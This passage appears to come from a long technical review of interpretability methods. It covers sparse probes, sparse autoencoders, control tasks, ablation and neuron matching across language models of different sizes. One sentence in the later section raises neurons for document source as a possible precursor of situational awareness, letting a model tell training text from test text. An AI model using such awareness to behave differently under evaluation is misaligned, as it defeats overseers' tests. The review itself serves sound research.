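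Whether the same probe results show a trend can depend on the threshold for "enough" neurons. If a probe must reach an AUC of 0.86, Qwen 3 1.7B needs four neurons and the two larger models need one. If it must reach 97% of the model's own 16-neuron score, all three models need four. The fixed threshold mixes how much a model represents with how concentrated that representation is, while the relative threshold isolates concentration. Comparing whole curves, as Gurnee and colleagues did, also mixes the two.

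F1 also depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. A probe that flags every example scores 0.67 on the gender dataset, where half the examples are positive, and 0.20 on the language datasets, where 11% are. For gender, an F1 of 0.7 is therefore barely better than flagging every example, but for French it is fairly good. This doesn't favour either model size by itself, but an average over features combines scores with very different amounts of room to improve.

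Averages also hide which features changed. If 18 of 20 features stay the same and two rise from 0.5 to 1, the average rises by 0.05, just as it would if all 20 rose by 0.05. The first pattern suggests that dedicated neurons have appeared for two features, while the second could come from having more candidate neurons to choose from. Plotting each feature's change with its uncertainty would distinguish the two patterns.

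### Passage averages and easy negatives

The Pythia probes for languages, programming languages and document sources used activations averaged over passages of up to 512 tokens. Averaging can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose a neuron's activation is only 0.2 standard deviations higher on French tokens. Its F1 on single tokens is about 0.54 in a balanced dataset, barely better than guessing. Averaging over 100 independent tokens widens the gap to 2 standard deviations and raises the F1 to 0.84. With 400 tokens, the F1 reaches 0.98. Real tokens in a passage are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but it could still bring the F1 of a weak detector close to 1 at every model size and hide a trend.

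Averaging activations over a passage can also hide neuron splitting. If one neuron responds to French nouns and another to French verbs, either one alone will identify nearly any French passage, but a probe on single tokens would need both. Some of the difference between document-level features and token-level features such as grammar could therefore come from how the researchers prepared the activations. Running the document-level probes on single tokens as well would show how much.

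The choice of negative examples can also hide a trend. If the negatives are easy, probes on small models may already score near 1, leaving larger models no room to improve. Harder negatives could show that only the larger models distinguish a feature from closely related ones.

Easy negatives can also make a neuron look far more specific than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare among the negatives to affect the score. Suppose a neuron fires on every title and on 1% of other tokens. Its precision is 97% in a dataset where 26% of examples are titles, but only 33% in ordinary text where titles make up 0.5% of tokens. Researchers can check for this by measuring how the chosen neurons in each model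 respond to a large sample of unfiltered text.

### Unions, intersections and superposition

A feature can take several neurons to read without being in superposition. It may be a union, such as "is an athlete" divided among neurons for five sports, or an intersection, such as "is a living female soccer player". Suppose every neuron perfectly detects its own property and the five sports are equally common among athletes. Suppose also that half of the people in the dataset are alive, half are female and half play soccer, with the three properties independent of one another. A probe would then score as follows.

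| Neurons used | F1 for the athlete | F1 for the living female soccer player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both columns look like evidence of a distributed feature, but neither case contains a polysemantic neuron. Checking whether the neurons activate together identifies the union, because each athlete activates only one of the sport neurons.

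Co-activation can't distinguish the intersection from superposition, because in both cases all three neurons fire for every living female soccer player. Precision and recall can't either, because in both cases each neuron has high recall and low precision. A researcher has to check what each neuron fires on outside the target group. A neuron for being female should also fire on female politicians and singers, while a neuron in superposition should fire on things with no obvious connection. This check requires a dataset in which the three properties vary separately, along with a broad sample of other text. If a deeper model spreads the three neurons over several layers, a probe on any single layer will also miss part of the representation.

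A feature can also take several neurons to represent because its direction doesn't align with any single neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise distinguishes this misalignment from superposition.

If a sparse probe for athletes needs more neurons in a larger model, the model could have replaced an athlete neuron with neurons for each sport, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret, or moved the athlete feature into superposition, which makes them harder to interpret. The probe could give the same result in both cases.

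### Labels at one level of detail

Neuron splitting makes broad features look less sparse and narrow ones look sparser, so Gurnee and colleagues warn that a dataset that suits one model size may not suit another.

Their datasets would allow a partial test because they label some features at two levels of generality. They include both "is an athlete" and five particular sports, and both "comes from GitHub" and nine programming languages. If features split as models grow, the best neuron for GitHub should get worse at detecting GitHub text, while the best neuron for Python should get better at detecting Python. If larger models instead represent code more sparsely, both should improve.

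A fuller test would use labels derived from both models. Researchers could find the 100 most selective neurons in the small model, describe what each responds to, and use those descriptions to label fresh text. They could do the same for the large model and then probe both models with both sets of labels. If a probe needs several of the large model's neurons to detect each of the small model's features, while even a dense probe on the small model cannot detect the large model's features, the large model has a finer set of categories. Using labels from only one model would tend to make that model look sparser.

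### When a neuron recognises a word

Another confound is that neurons may respond to a word whatever it means. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" looks polysemantic if the labels are meanings, but it may just be a detector for the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses and compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

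| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" the lender and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the feed-forward activations for the same word with different meanings were more alike than those for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express this as a ratio, where S is the average similarity of each kind of pair:

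R = [S(same word, different meaning) − S(different word, same meaning)] / [S(both same) − S(both different)]

A positive value means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

The first-layer value was higher in larger models, at 0.84 in Pythia 1B and 0.91 in both Pythia 6.9B and 12B. Most of this increase comes from the token embeddings, for which R rose from 0.82 to 0.89 across the same three models. Ait Hou and Hwa emphasise that R is higher in the first layer than in the embeddings, but in Pythia the gap is only 0.015 to 0.028. The difference between model sizes mostly disappears in deeper layers. The lowest value in any layer was 0.29 in both GPT-2 and Pythia 12B.

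How far this inflates estimates of polysemanticity is less clear. Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 shared a word. But they had selected words with several meanings, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text. Their correction reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers, which they consider a lower bound.

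A sparse probe can succeed merely by recognising particular words. Pronouns and determiners form short lists, so a few neurons that respond to "she", "they" and "it" could be mistaken for a representation of pronouns. In Pythia, attention runs in parallel with the first feed-forward layer, so that layer receives only the current token, and any single-token feature a probe finds there must come from that token's identity. If the best layer for a feature is the first one in some models and a later one in others, comparing those models mixes word recognition with something closer to grammar. Training the probe on some words and testing it on others would show which of the two it has found.

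### Controls for what the probe learns

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a general test for this kind of shortcut. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. Since the labels have no pattern, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They subtracted the accuracy on these random labels from the accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. This is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron, so "control gap" is a clearer name here.

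On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the random labels, a control gap of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random labels, a gap of only 4.5 points. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the second had the larger gap (31.4 points compared with 26.0). A comparison between model sizes could reverse in the same way.

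Sparse probes can memorise much less, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues chose them. A one-neuron probe has only a coefficient, a constant and the choice of neuron. Choosing one neuron from 2,048 takes 11 bits and choosing one from 16,384 takes 14, so a wider layer hardly adds to what the probe can memorise. Memorisation is a more serious concern for a probe that uses 256 neurons.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language because they give each word one fixed label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe. If larger models encode word identity more clearly,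 subtracting control accuracy from task accuracy would lower their scores for having more information. Researchers comparing model sizes should report both accuracies as well as the difference.

A more targeted control shuffles the real labels while preserving the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether a probe might be relying on a state's position in the text by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate intact. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled versions. For parts of speech, the equivalent control shuffles labels among occurrences of the same word. A probe that does no better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones has learned only how often each word is a noun or a verb.

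Width can also help a probe even when the model is untrained. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that even random features carry much information that a probe can decode. Probing an untrained copy of each model would show how much of a trend comes from architecture alone.

### Whether the model uses the neurons

A probe can find neurons that carry information the model never uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this on a multilingual version of BERT, using grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. They ranked the 768 coordinates of each word's representation in three ways and then changed the highest-ranked ones. (They call the coordinates neurons, but these come from the output of a layer, not from just after the nonlinearity.)

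Ranking neurons by difference in means usually gave lower probing accuracy than the other rankings, but changing its top neurons was the most effective way to alter the property in the model's output. A ranking can therefore be better at finding neurons that carry information about a property but worse at finding the ones the model uses. Some classifiers also did better with random neurons than others did with their top-ranked ones, so a high score may reflect a good classifier more than a good choice of neurons.

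Their results also give reason for caution about ablation. In one of the earlier layers, they could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero without changing the model's predictions. Shifting coordinates worked much better than zeroing them. To change a Spanish word from masculine to feminine, they moved each selected coordinate in the direction of its average for feminine words, taking larger steps for higher-ranked coordinates. Shifting 50 coordinates produced the right word with its gender switched 37% of the time, while zeroing 50 never did. The weak effects of ablation in Pythia 6.9B may therefore understate how much the model uses those neurons. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the related argument that ablating a single direction does not test whether a model needs it.

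Causal methods can measure sparsity directly by finding the smallest set of neurons that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B and needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates from the layers' outputs. They found a similar advantage for neurons in the 9B model. This is good evidence that neurons are meaningful units at both sizes, but they did not test whether the larger model needed fewer neurons.

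### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive study could use the Pythia models and a second family whose models were all trained on the same data. Researchers would label each feature at two or more levels of detail and prepare both easy and hard negatives, with test words that never appear in the probes' training data. They would fit the probes and choose neurons on one part of the data, choose the layer on another and compute the scores on a third.

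For each feature, the main quantity would be the alignment advantage at k neurons:

A(k) = F1 of the best k neurons − F1 of the best k random mixtures

Both terms would use the same layer and the same number of candidates, so a larger pool would not by itself raise A. The study would report A for every feature at equal counts and equal fractions, alongside the score of a dense probe. It would repeat the measurement on untrained models and with labels shuffled within words. Finally, the researchers would test whether shifting the selected neurons changes the model's output in the expected way more than shifting the same number of random mixtures does.

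| As models grow | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The best neuron and the best mixture improve equally | Features are easier to read, or the pool is larger |
| A(1) rises for both broad and narrow labels | Representations become sparser |
| A(1) falls for broad labels and rises for narrow ones | Neurons split |
| A(1) rises, but shifting the neuron changes the output less | Information is concentrated in neurons the model relies on less, or has backups for |
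| A(1) varies as much between random seeds as between sizes | There is no detectable trend |

Testing the last possibility requires several training runs at each size. Dravid and colleagues had Pythia models trained with different seeds at sizes up to 410 million parameters, so researchers could start with those. Testing the trend up to 6.9 billion parameters would require new training runs, which would probably cost far more than all the probing.

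## Whether the trend holds for learned features as well as neurons

Counting neurons makes sense if models represent features with individual neurons. If features are directions instead, the count partly measures how closely those directions line up with the neuron axes. Suppose a small model represents French along the direction (0.71, 0.71) across two neurons, while a larger model represents it along (1, 0). Reading the whole signal takes two neurons in the small model and one in the large model, so French looks sparser in the large one, even though each model uses one direction for French and only the angle differs.

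The angle still matters in practice, since one neuron is easier to switch off than two. But if features are directions, we also want to know what happens to the directions themselves with scale, and the usual way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder. We can then measure how many learned units are active on each token, which resembles activation sparsity, or how many it takes to read one recognisable feature, which is representational sparsity with learned units in place of neurons. Most of the evidence on model size concerns the number active on each token.

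### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, usually from the residual stream, and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as a baseline, an encoder first computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

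The vector z has n elements, one for each unit in the dictionary, and n is normally several times the length of x or more. A decoder then computes the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one unit. The decoder multiplies each direction by its unit's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant λ, so every active unit increases the loss and most units stay at zero. L0 is the average number of nonzero elements in z per token.

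This penalty controls L0 only indirectly, and it also shrinks the activations of the units that remain. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and L0 equals k. They used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million units on GPT-4.

### Why L0 is not a property of the model

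The researcher sets L0 directly before training with TopK, and largely determines it through the choice of λ with the older loss. A lower L0 makes the reconstruction less accurate, but a larger dictionary can make up for this.

Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off in GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, as a share of the error from always predicting the mean activation:

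error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

It gives roughly these values:

| Dictionary size | L0 = 32 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million units | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million units | 0.30 | 0.23 |

By the same formula, a dictionary of 1 million units with about 80 active would have about the same error as one of 16 million with 32 active, so the L0 of the same activations depends on the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a unit for every possible activation. It would give a perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 for any model, and so would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

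There is also no agreed way to choose the best L0. In GPT-2 small, raising L0 made units harder to explain with simple patterns of tokens, but up to a point it made them better at detecting known features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a dictionary with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features. If so, and if the correct L0 depends on model size, using the same L0 for every model would distort some dictionaries more than others.

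Researchers can compare reconstruction error at equal L0, or the combinations of L0 and dictionary size that give equal error. Either way, they have to decide whether "the same dictionary size" means the same number of units or the same multiple of the residual stream's width.

### Larger models at a fixed L0

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With L0 fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

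This result would follow if larger models represent more features, because the dictionary would need more entries even if each feature still had one direction. It would also follow if each token activated more features, since 32 units would then cover a smaller share of them. With L0 fixed, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Neither implies that any particular feature has become more spread out.

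*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports more recent figures from dictionaries trained with an L0 of 64 on the middle layer of several models. Each dictionary had four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. The paper uses the results to make a point about evaluation rather than model size, but they include four Pythia models and two Gemma 2 models.

In many models, a few very large values in the residual stream make one direction account for most of the variance. In these Pythia models, it accounts for 82% to 96%. A dictionary can score well by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly while missing much of the remaining variance, so the table gives the unexplained variance both in total and outside the dominant direction. The last two columns show the error left when every token is reconstructed from the same 64 principal components, and the increase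 in the model's loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Model | Stream width | Total error | Error outside the dominant direction | Same, with 64 principal components | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 2.0% | 11% | 34% | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 1.0% | 15% | 44% | 0.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.9% | 23% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1.3% | 28% | 74% | 0.24 |
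| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 4.7% | 21% | 52% | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 6.7% | 22% | 52% | 0.08 |

Larger models are harder to describe with 64 active units by some measures of error but not others. In Pythia, the error outside the dominant direction rises steadily with size, while the total error and the effect on the model's loss fall and then rise. In Gemma, the larger model has a higher total error, about the same error outside the dominant direction, and a slightly smaller increase in loss.

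Even the steady rise in Pythia may have little to do with features, because 64 numbers describe a vector with 512 dimensions much more fully than one with 4,096. A fixed set of 64 principal components, which isn't designed to capture sparse features, also does worse in the larger models, by a similar factor. The dictionary's error is about 35% of the components' error in the three smaller Pythia models and 38% in the largest. If the 64 components are instead chosen separately for each token, as a dictionary's active units are, the dictionary's error falls from 55% of theirs in Pythia 70M to 44% in Pythia 6.9B. By that standard, sparse description works relatively better in the larger model.

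Training could also contribute. All the dictionaries trained for the same number of steps, but the one for Pythia 6.9B has eight times as many units as the one for Pythia 70M. At the same L0, an average unit in the larger dictionary fires an eighth as often, so it has fewer chances to learn.

Gao and colleagues' result is probably less vulnerable to a dominant direction, because they rescaled every activation vector to the same length before training. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, this brought the error outside the dominant direction to within about 3% of the total error.

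### What the open dictionary suites can show

Researchers now have dictionaries for many more models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open suites, four of which cover several sizes of one model family. Most published work with these suites is about something other than model size.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for dense Qwen models from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, all with an L0 of either 50 or 100. The Qwen team chose both values in advance, so they aren't evidence that sparsity stays constant with scale. The team also gave every dense model a dictionary sixteen times as wide as its residual stream.

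The Gemma Scope 2 suite is better suited to comparing model sizes. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), it covers Gemma 3 models with 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, with the same dictionary sizes and three target ranges of L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used matched dictionaries from the suite for the 1B, 12B and 27B models, each with 16,384 units and an L0 between 10 and 20. It tested whether automatic descriptions of units hold up across languages and rewordings, and found the same pattern at all three sizes. No one appears to have published a comparison of reconstruction error across these matched dictionaries.

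Other studies check that a method works at more than one model size. *SAEBench* (2025) tested dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million units on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found trends shared by both models, such as better sparse probing scores in later layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained dictionaries on Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8B Llama model, over 97% of the units in a 32,768-unit dictionary still had distinct directions. The dictionary was therefore not too large for the model, but a nearly full dictionary cannot show how many more features the model has.

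### Splitting and absorption

The problem with broad and narrow labels also applies to dictionaries. A small dictionary might have one unit for French text, while a larger dictionary trained on the same model may have separate units for French news, French dialogue and French legal documents. This is called feature splitting. It resembles neuron splitting, except that only the dictionary has changed, not the model.

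Absorption is harder to notice. For example, a model might represent the token "short" with two directions, one for words that begin with S and one for the word itself. A dictionary could use a separate unit for each direction, or it could give the "short" unit the sum of both and leave the general S unit off for that token. The second option reconstructs the token equally well with one fewer active unit, so training favours it. The S unit then looks like a detector for words beginning with S, with unexplained gaps at "short" and any other word common enough to have its own unit. If 30% of S words have been absorbed, the S unit's recall falls to 0.7 and its F1 falls to 0.82, even with no false positives.

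Both effects increase the number of units needed to read a broad feature, and both depend on choices about the dictionary. If a small and a large model have dictionaries of equal size but the large model has more features, its dictionary has fewer units per feature and will probably divide features more coarsely. If the dictionary grows with the model, broad features may split in the large model only because its dictionary is bigger. A probe for French could then need one unit in the small model and three in the large one, even if both models represent French identically.

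The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries address part of this problem. Their training method, called Matryoshka, requires nested subsets of the dictionary to work on their own, so that one dictionary captures both broad and narrow features. A comparison could then match models at several levels of detail, but the first thousand units, for example, might still not represent equally broad features in a small model and a large one.

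Dictionary units also depend on the random seed. In the Pythia dictionaries with an L0 of 64, the share of units with a close match in a second dictionary trained on the same model was 47% for 70M, 49% for 160M, 63% for 1.4B and 62% for 6.9B. Using learned units instead of neurons therefore replaces one arbitrary set of axes with another, although the neurons at least stay the same when the researcher repeats the analysis.

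### How many learned units a feature needs

Running k-sparse probes on dictionary units in models of several sizes would answer this question directly. No one appears to have done this with matched dictionaries, or to have published a comparison of how often splitting or absorption occurs at different model sizes. Existing studies mostly compare learned units with another kind of unit in the same model.

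Gao and colleagues trained probes on single units for 61 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment and language identification. In both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the best dictionary unit predicted the label better than the best coordinate of the residual stream. Feed-forward neurons are a stronger baseline than stream coordinates, and in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests they matched the dictionary units of transcoders on most kinds of task. So it is not clear that learned units give a sparser reading of ordinary features than neurons do.

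Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, come closest to counting learned units per concept at two model sizes. They define atoms as directions that can reconstruct a model's activations in sparse combinations while remaining distinguishable from one another. They looked for atoms using sparse autoencoders, then matched them to the basic units of meaning in HowNet, an expert-annotated knowledge base. For each meaning, they searched all layers for the set of atoms whose combined activity best matched the words HowNet lists under it.

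A single atom was enough for only about 1% of meanings. Most needed more than six atoms in each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meanings that covered more words needed more atoms, as expected if the atoms are narrower than HowNet's categories. The results show no sign of a large difference between the two Gemma models, but Hu and colleagues do not test for one, and the models' atom counts could differ considerably while both exceed six.

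They do report how well the dictionaries performed on both Gemma models. With 50 active units, the share of variance explained was slightly lower in the 9B model, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely:

| Text | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.7% ± 7.1 | 87.4% ± 7.6 |
| Wikidata | 92.2% ± 4.3 | 90.6% ± 6.7 |

A second measure, stability, did increase clearly with model size. It reflects how much of the dictionary meets a condition for telling combinations of units apart. If K units are active at once, the overlap between any two directions must be below 1/(2K − 1), which is about 0.01 for 50 units. On a scale from 0 to 100, stability rose from 39 in the 2B model to 49 in the 9B model on Wikipedia, and from 42 to 54 on Wikidata. But a wider residual stream has more room for directions that barely overlap, so stability could rise without any change in how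 many units a concept needs.

### Sparser representations on unfamiliar inputs

Comparisons between model sizes normally use the same test text for every model. A larger model usually finds that text easier, and this may affect sparsity by itself. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder or less familiar inputs produce sparser representations. They took the vector in the final layer at the last token of the prompt and measured how much of its squared size lies in its largest coordinates:

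Top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors were sparser on average for harder mathematics problems. In the 3B model, average sparsity rose when the same multiple-choice questions were given more wrong options, going from 10 options to 15 and then 20. It also rose with longer contexts and with passages that contradicted what the model had learned. The pattern for contradictory passages also held in Qwen and Llama models with about 70 billion parameters. These are differences between averages, and individual inputs vary a good deal.

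To see where the effect comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts linked by logical rules. The effect appeared consistently only in the largest model, which had 1.34 billion parameters. After 2,500 training steps, its top-10% energy was 45.7% on facts from training, 45.9% on new combinations of a familiar kind and 46.2% on combinations of an unfamiliar kind. The corresponding figures for the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, were 42.1%, 42.0% and 42.3%.

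The gap between the two models is several times larger than the gap between easy and hard inputs, but it is poor evidence that size increases sparsity. In the largest model, top-5% energy rose from 27.5% to about 32% in the first 1,300 steps, then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000. The comparison at 2,500 steps was therefore made while the large model's value was still falling from its peak. The final value is almost exactly what a vector of random, normally distributed numbers would give (27.9%), so by the end of training the model was not concentrating its activations on particular coordinates.

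This result was measured on residual stream coordinates and may not hold for neurons or dictionary units. The effect cannot appear in the L0 of a TopK dictionary, which is the same for every token, so any difference would have to appear in the reconstruction error. If the effect does extend to neurons, text that is familiar to the large model but not to the small one would make the small model look sparser on a shared test set. This could hide a real increase in sparsity with size, but it could not by itself have produced the increase that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia.

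Researchers could test whether familiarity with the text explains the trend by plotting sparsity against loss on each passage, with a separate curve for each model size. If the curves coincide, size affects sparsity only by making the text easier to predict. If the larger model is sparser even on passages where both models have the same loss, familiarity cannot explain the difference. The passages would need the same mix of subjects at each level of loss, so that effects of topic aren't mistaken for effects of difficulty.

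## Comparing interpretability results across model sizes

Researchers often study a small model because it takes less compute, then want to draw conclusions about a large one. How reliable those conclusions are depends on the kind of feature and on what the researchers carry over, such as a neuron, a direction, a labelled dataset or an ablation result.

### Finding a small model's neuron in a larger one

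Evidence that neurons recur across models comes from models of similar size. Dravid and colleagues didn't look for matching neurons between small and large models, and even between models of equal size, most neurons had no match. A neuron picked at random from a small model therefore probably has no counterpart in a much larger one.

A neuron that responds to the language of a passage is more likely to have a counterpart in a model of another size than a neuron that responds to text in all capitals. Gurnee and colleagues found French neurons in both Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B, but a larger model may have split the all-capitals neuron into several. The feature for a phrase such as "social security" carries over, but the neuron probably doesn't, because there is no reason to expect another model to put the same mix of phrases on one neuron.

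A direct test would take fairly little compute. All the Pythia models divide text into the same tokens, so a researcher could correlate every neuron in Pythia 410M with every neuron in Pythia 6.9B. Dravid and colleagues needed between 4 and 192 GPU-hours to match two models, depending on the models' size.

Directions in the residual stream seem to carry over better than neurons. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a matrix P and a vector b that predict a larger model's activations from a smaller model's activations h:

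predicted activations = hP + b

Alongside P, the map from the small model to the large one, they trained a second map in the opposite direction and penalised the pair when applying one after the other did not recover the original input. Multiplying a direction from the small model by P gives the corresponding direction in the large one. To test the maps, they ran the small model up to a chosen layer, converted its activations with P, and ran the remaining layers of the large model on the result. The table shows the next-token prediction loss.

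| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small model, then large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

In two of the three pairs, the combination did clearly worse than the small model alone, so the two spaces are far from interchangeable. Individual directions transferred better. A probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on converted activations from Pythia 160M as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Vectors that made Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language worked well in the 9B model for some languages and poorly for others. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) likewise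 found that steering vectors can keep their effect when mapped from small models to large ones. But the larger model in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs is only two to five times the size of the smaller, whereas the Pythia probing study covered a hundredfold range.

### Features with no neuron in the small model

It is riskier to infer that a large model lacks a dedicated neuron because a small model lacks one. In Pythia, only the larger models had single neurons for facts about people and for some features of whole passages. A small model may also lack the feature altogether, as happened with the rare tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into training text. Mapping directions from a small model to a large one can't supply the missing features. For example, Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so its directions can cover at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the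 9B model.

This limits what we can learn about safety from small models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons that respond to a document's source could be a minimal precursor of situational awareness, because a model could use them to distinguish training text from test text. Failing to find such a neuron in Pythia 70M would be poor evidence that a larger model has none.

The inference works better for compound words, which rarely have neurons of their own even in newer dense models. Part-of-speech scores barely changed across the Pythia model sizes, so the absence of a verb neuron in a model at one end of that range is reasonable evidence about models at the other end. It is much weaker evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

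### Two neurons for JavaScript

To look for a neuron's counterpart in another model, a researcher first has to know what the neuron responds to. Researchers usually take the shortcut of reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but a test by Dravid and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong.

They had a language model label neurons in Pythia 6.9B using the 20 passages from the Pile that activated each neuron most strongly. They then chose the Rosetta neuron labelled as JavaScript-related that had the highest average activation on its 20 passages. They used the same rule to choose a neuron from the same layer that had no match in OPT. Both were JavaScript neurons, judging by their top examples.

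Next they measured both neurons' activations on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had about 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion. They then trained GPT-2 1.5B further on some of these selections and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, which had been 6.73 before this training.

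| How they selected functions | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Neuron without a match | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Word statistics fitted to JavaScript examples | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Asking Pythia 6.9B to name the language | 0.98 | Not reported |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Each selection was about as large as the JavaScript portion, so F1 is roughly the share of the selection that was JavaScript. That share was 98% for the Rosetta neuron and 9% for the unmatched neuron, barely above chance. The unmatched neuron fired on web-related code more broadly, especially PHP. Its selection still helped GPT-2 more than a random one, which makes sense if much of the selected text resembled JavaScript.

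A neuron's strongest activations can all be on JavaScript even when its average activation is higher on PHP. Suppose its activation is 10 on a construct that makes up 1% of JavaScript tokens, 1 on all other JavaScript tokens and 3 on every PHP token. Its 20 strongest activations will all be on JavaScript. But its average is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09 on JavaScript and 3 on PHP, so ranking functions by average activation puts PHP first. The neuron could still be an excellent detector of that one construct. Top examples show where a neuron peaks, but they show little of the moderate activations that make up most of its activity.

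If one of these neurons had come from a small model and the other from a large one, researchers comparing their top examples would have counted them as a match. They would probably have found the difference by correlating the neurons' activations over a broad sample of text, then testing both neurons on labelled examples not used to select them.

The score of 0.98 comes from one neuron in one model, so it doesn't show how selectivity changes with size. Repeating the whole procedure in every Pythia model would give a curve of selectivity against size. The score also doesn't measure how well the neuron distinguishes JavaScript from TypeScript, which looks very much like it, because CodeSearchNet doesn't include TypeScript.

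### Reusing a labelled dataset

Gurnee and colleagues point out that researchers can reuse a probing dataset on any model, apart from differences in tokenization. But neuron splitting can make the same labels less suitable for a larger model. Reuse is least safe for broad labels such as "capitals" and safest for labels such as "French", which apply to a whole passage and match neurons at both ends of the Pythia range.

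The format of the text can matter as well as the labels. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its layer in six mixture-of-experts models:

importance = ‖w‖ × √( Σ (p × a)² )

Here a is the neuron's activation on a token, w is the neuron's output weight vector, and p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, or zero if the router doesn't choose that expert. The sum is over all tokens in the sample.

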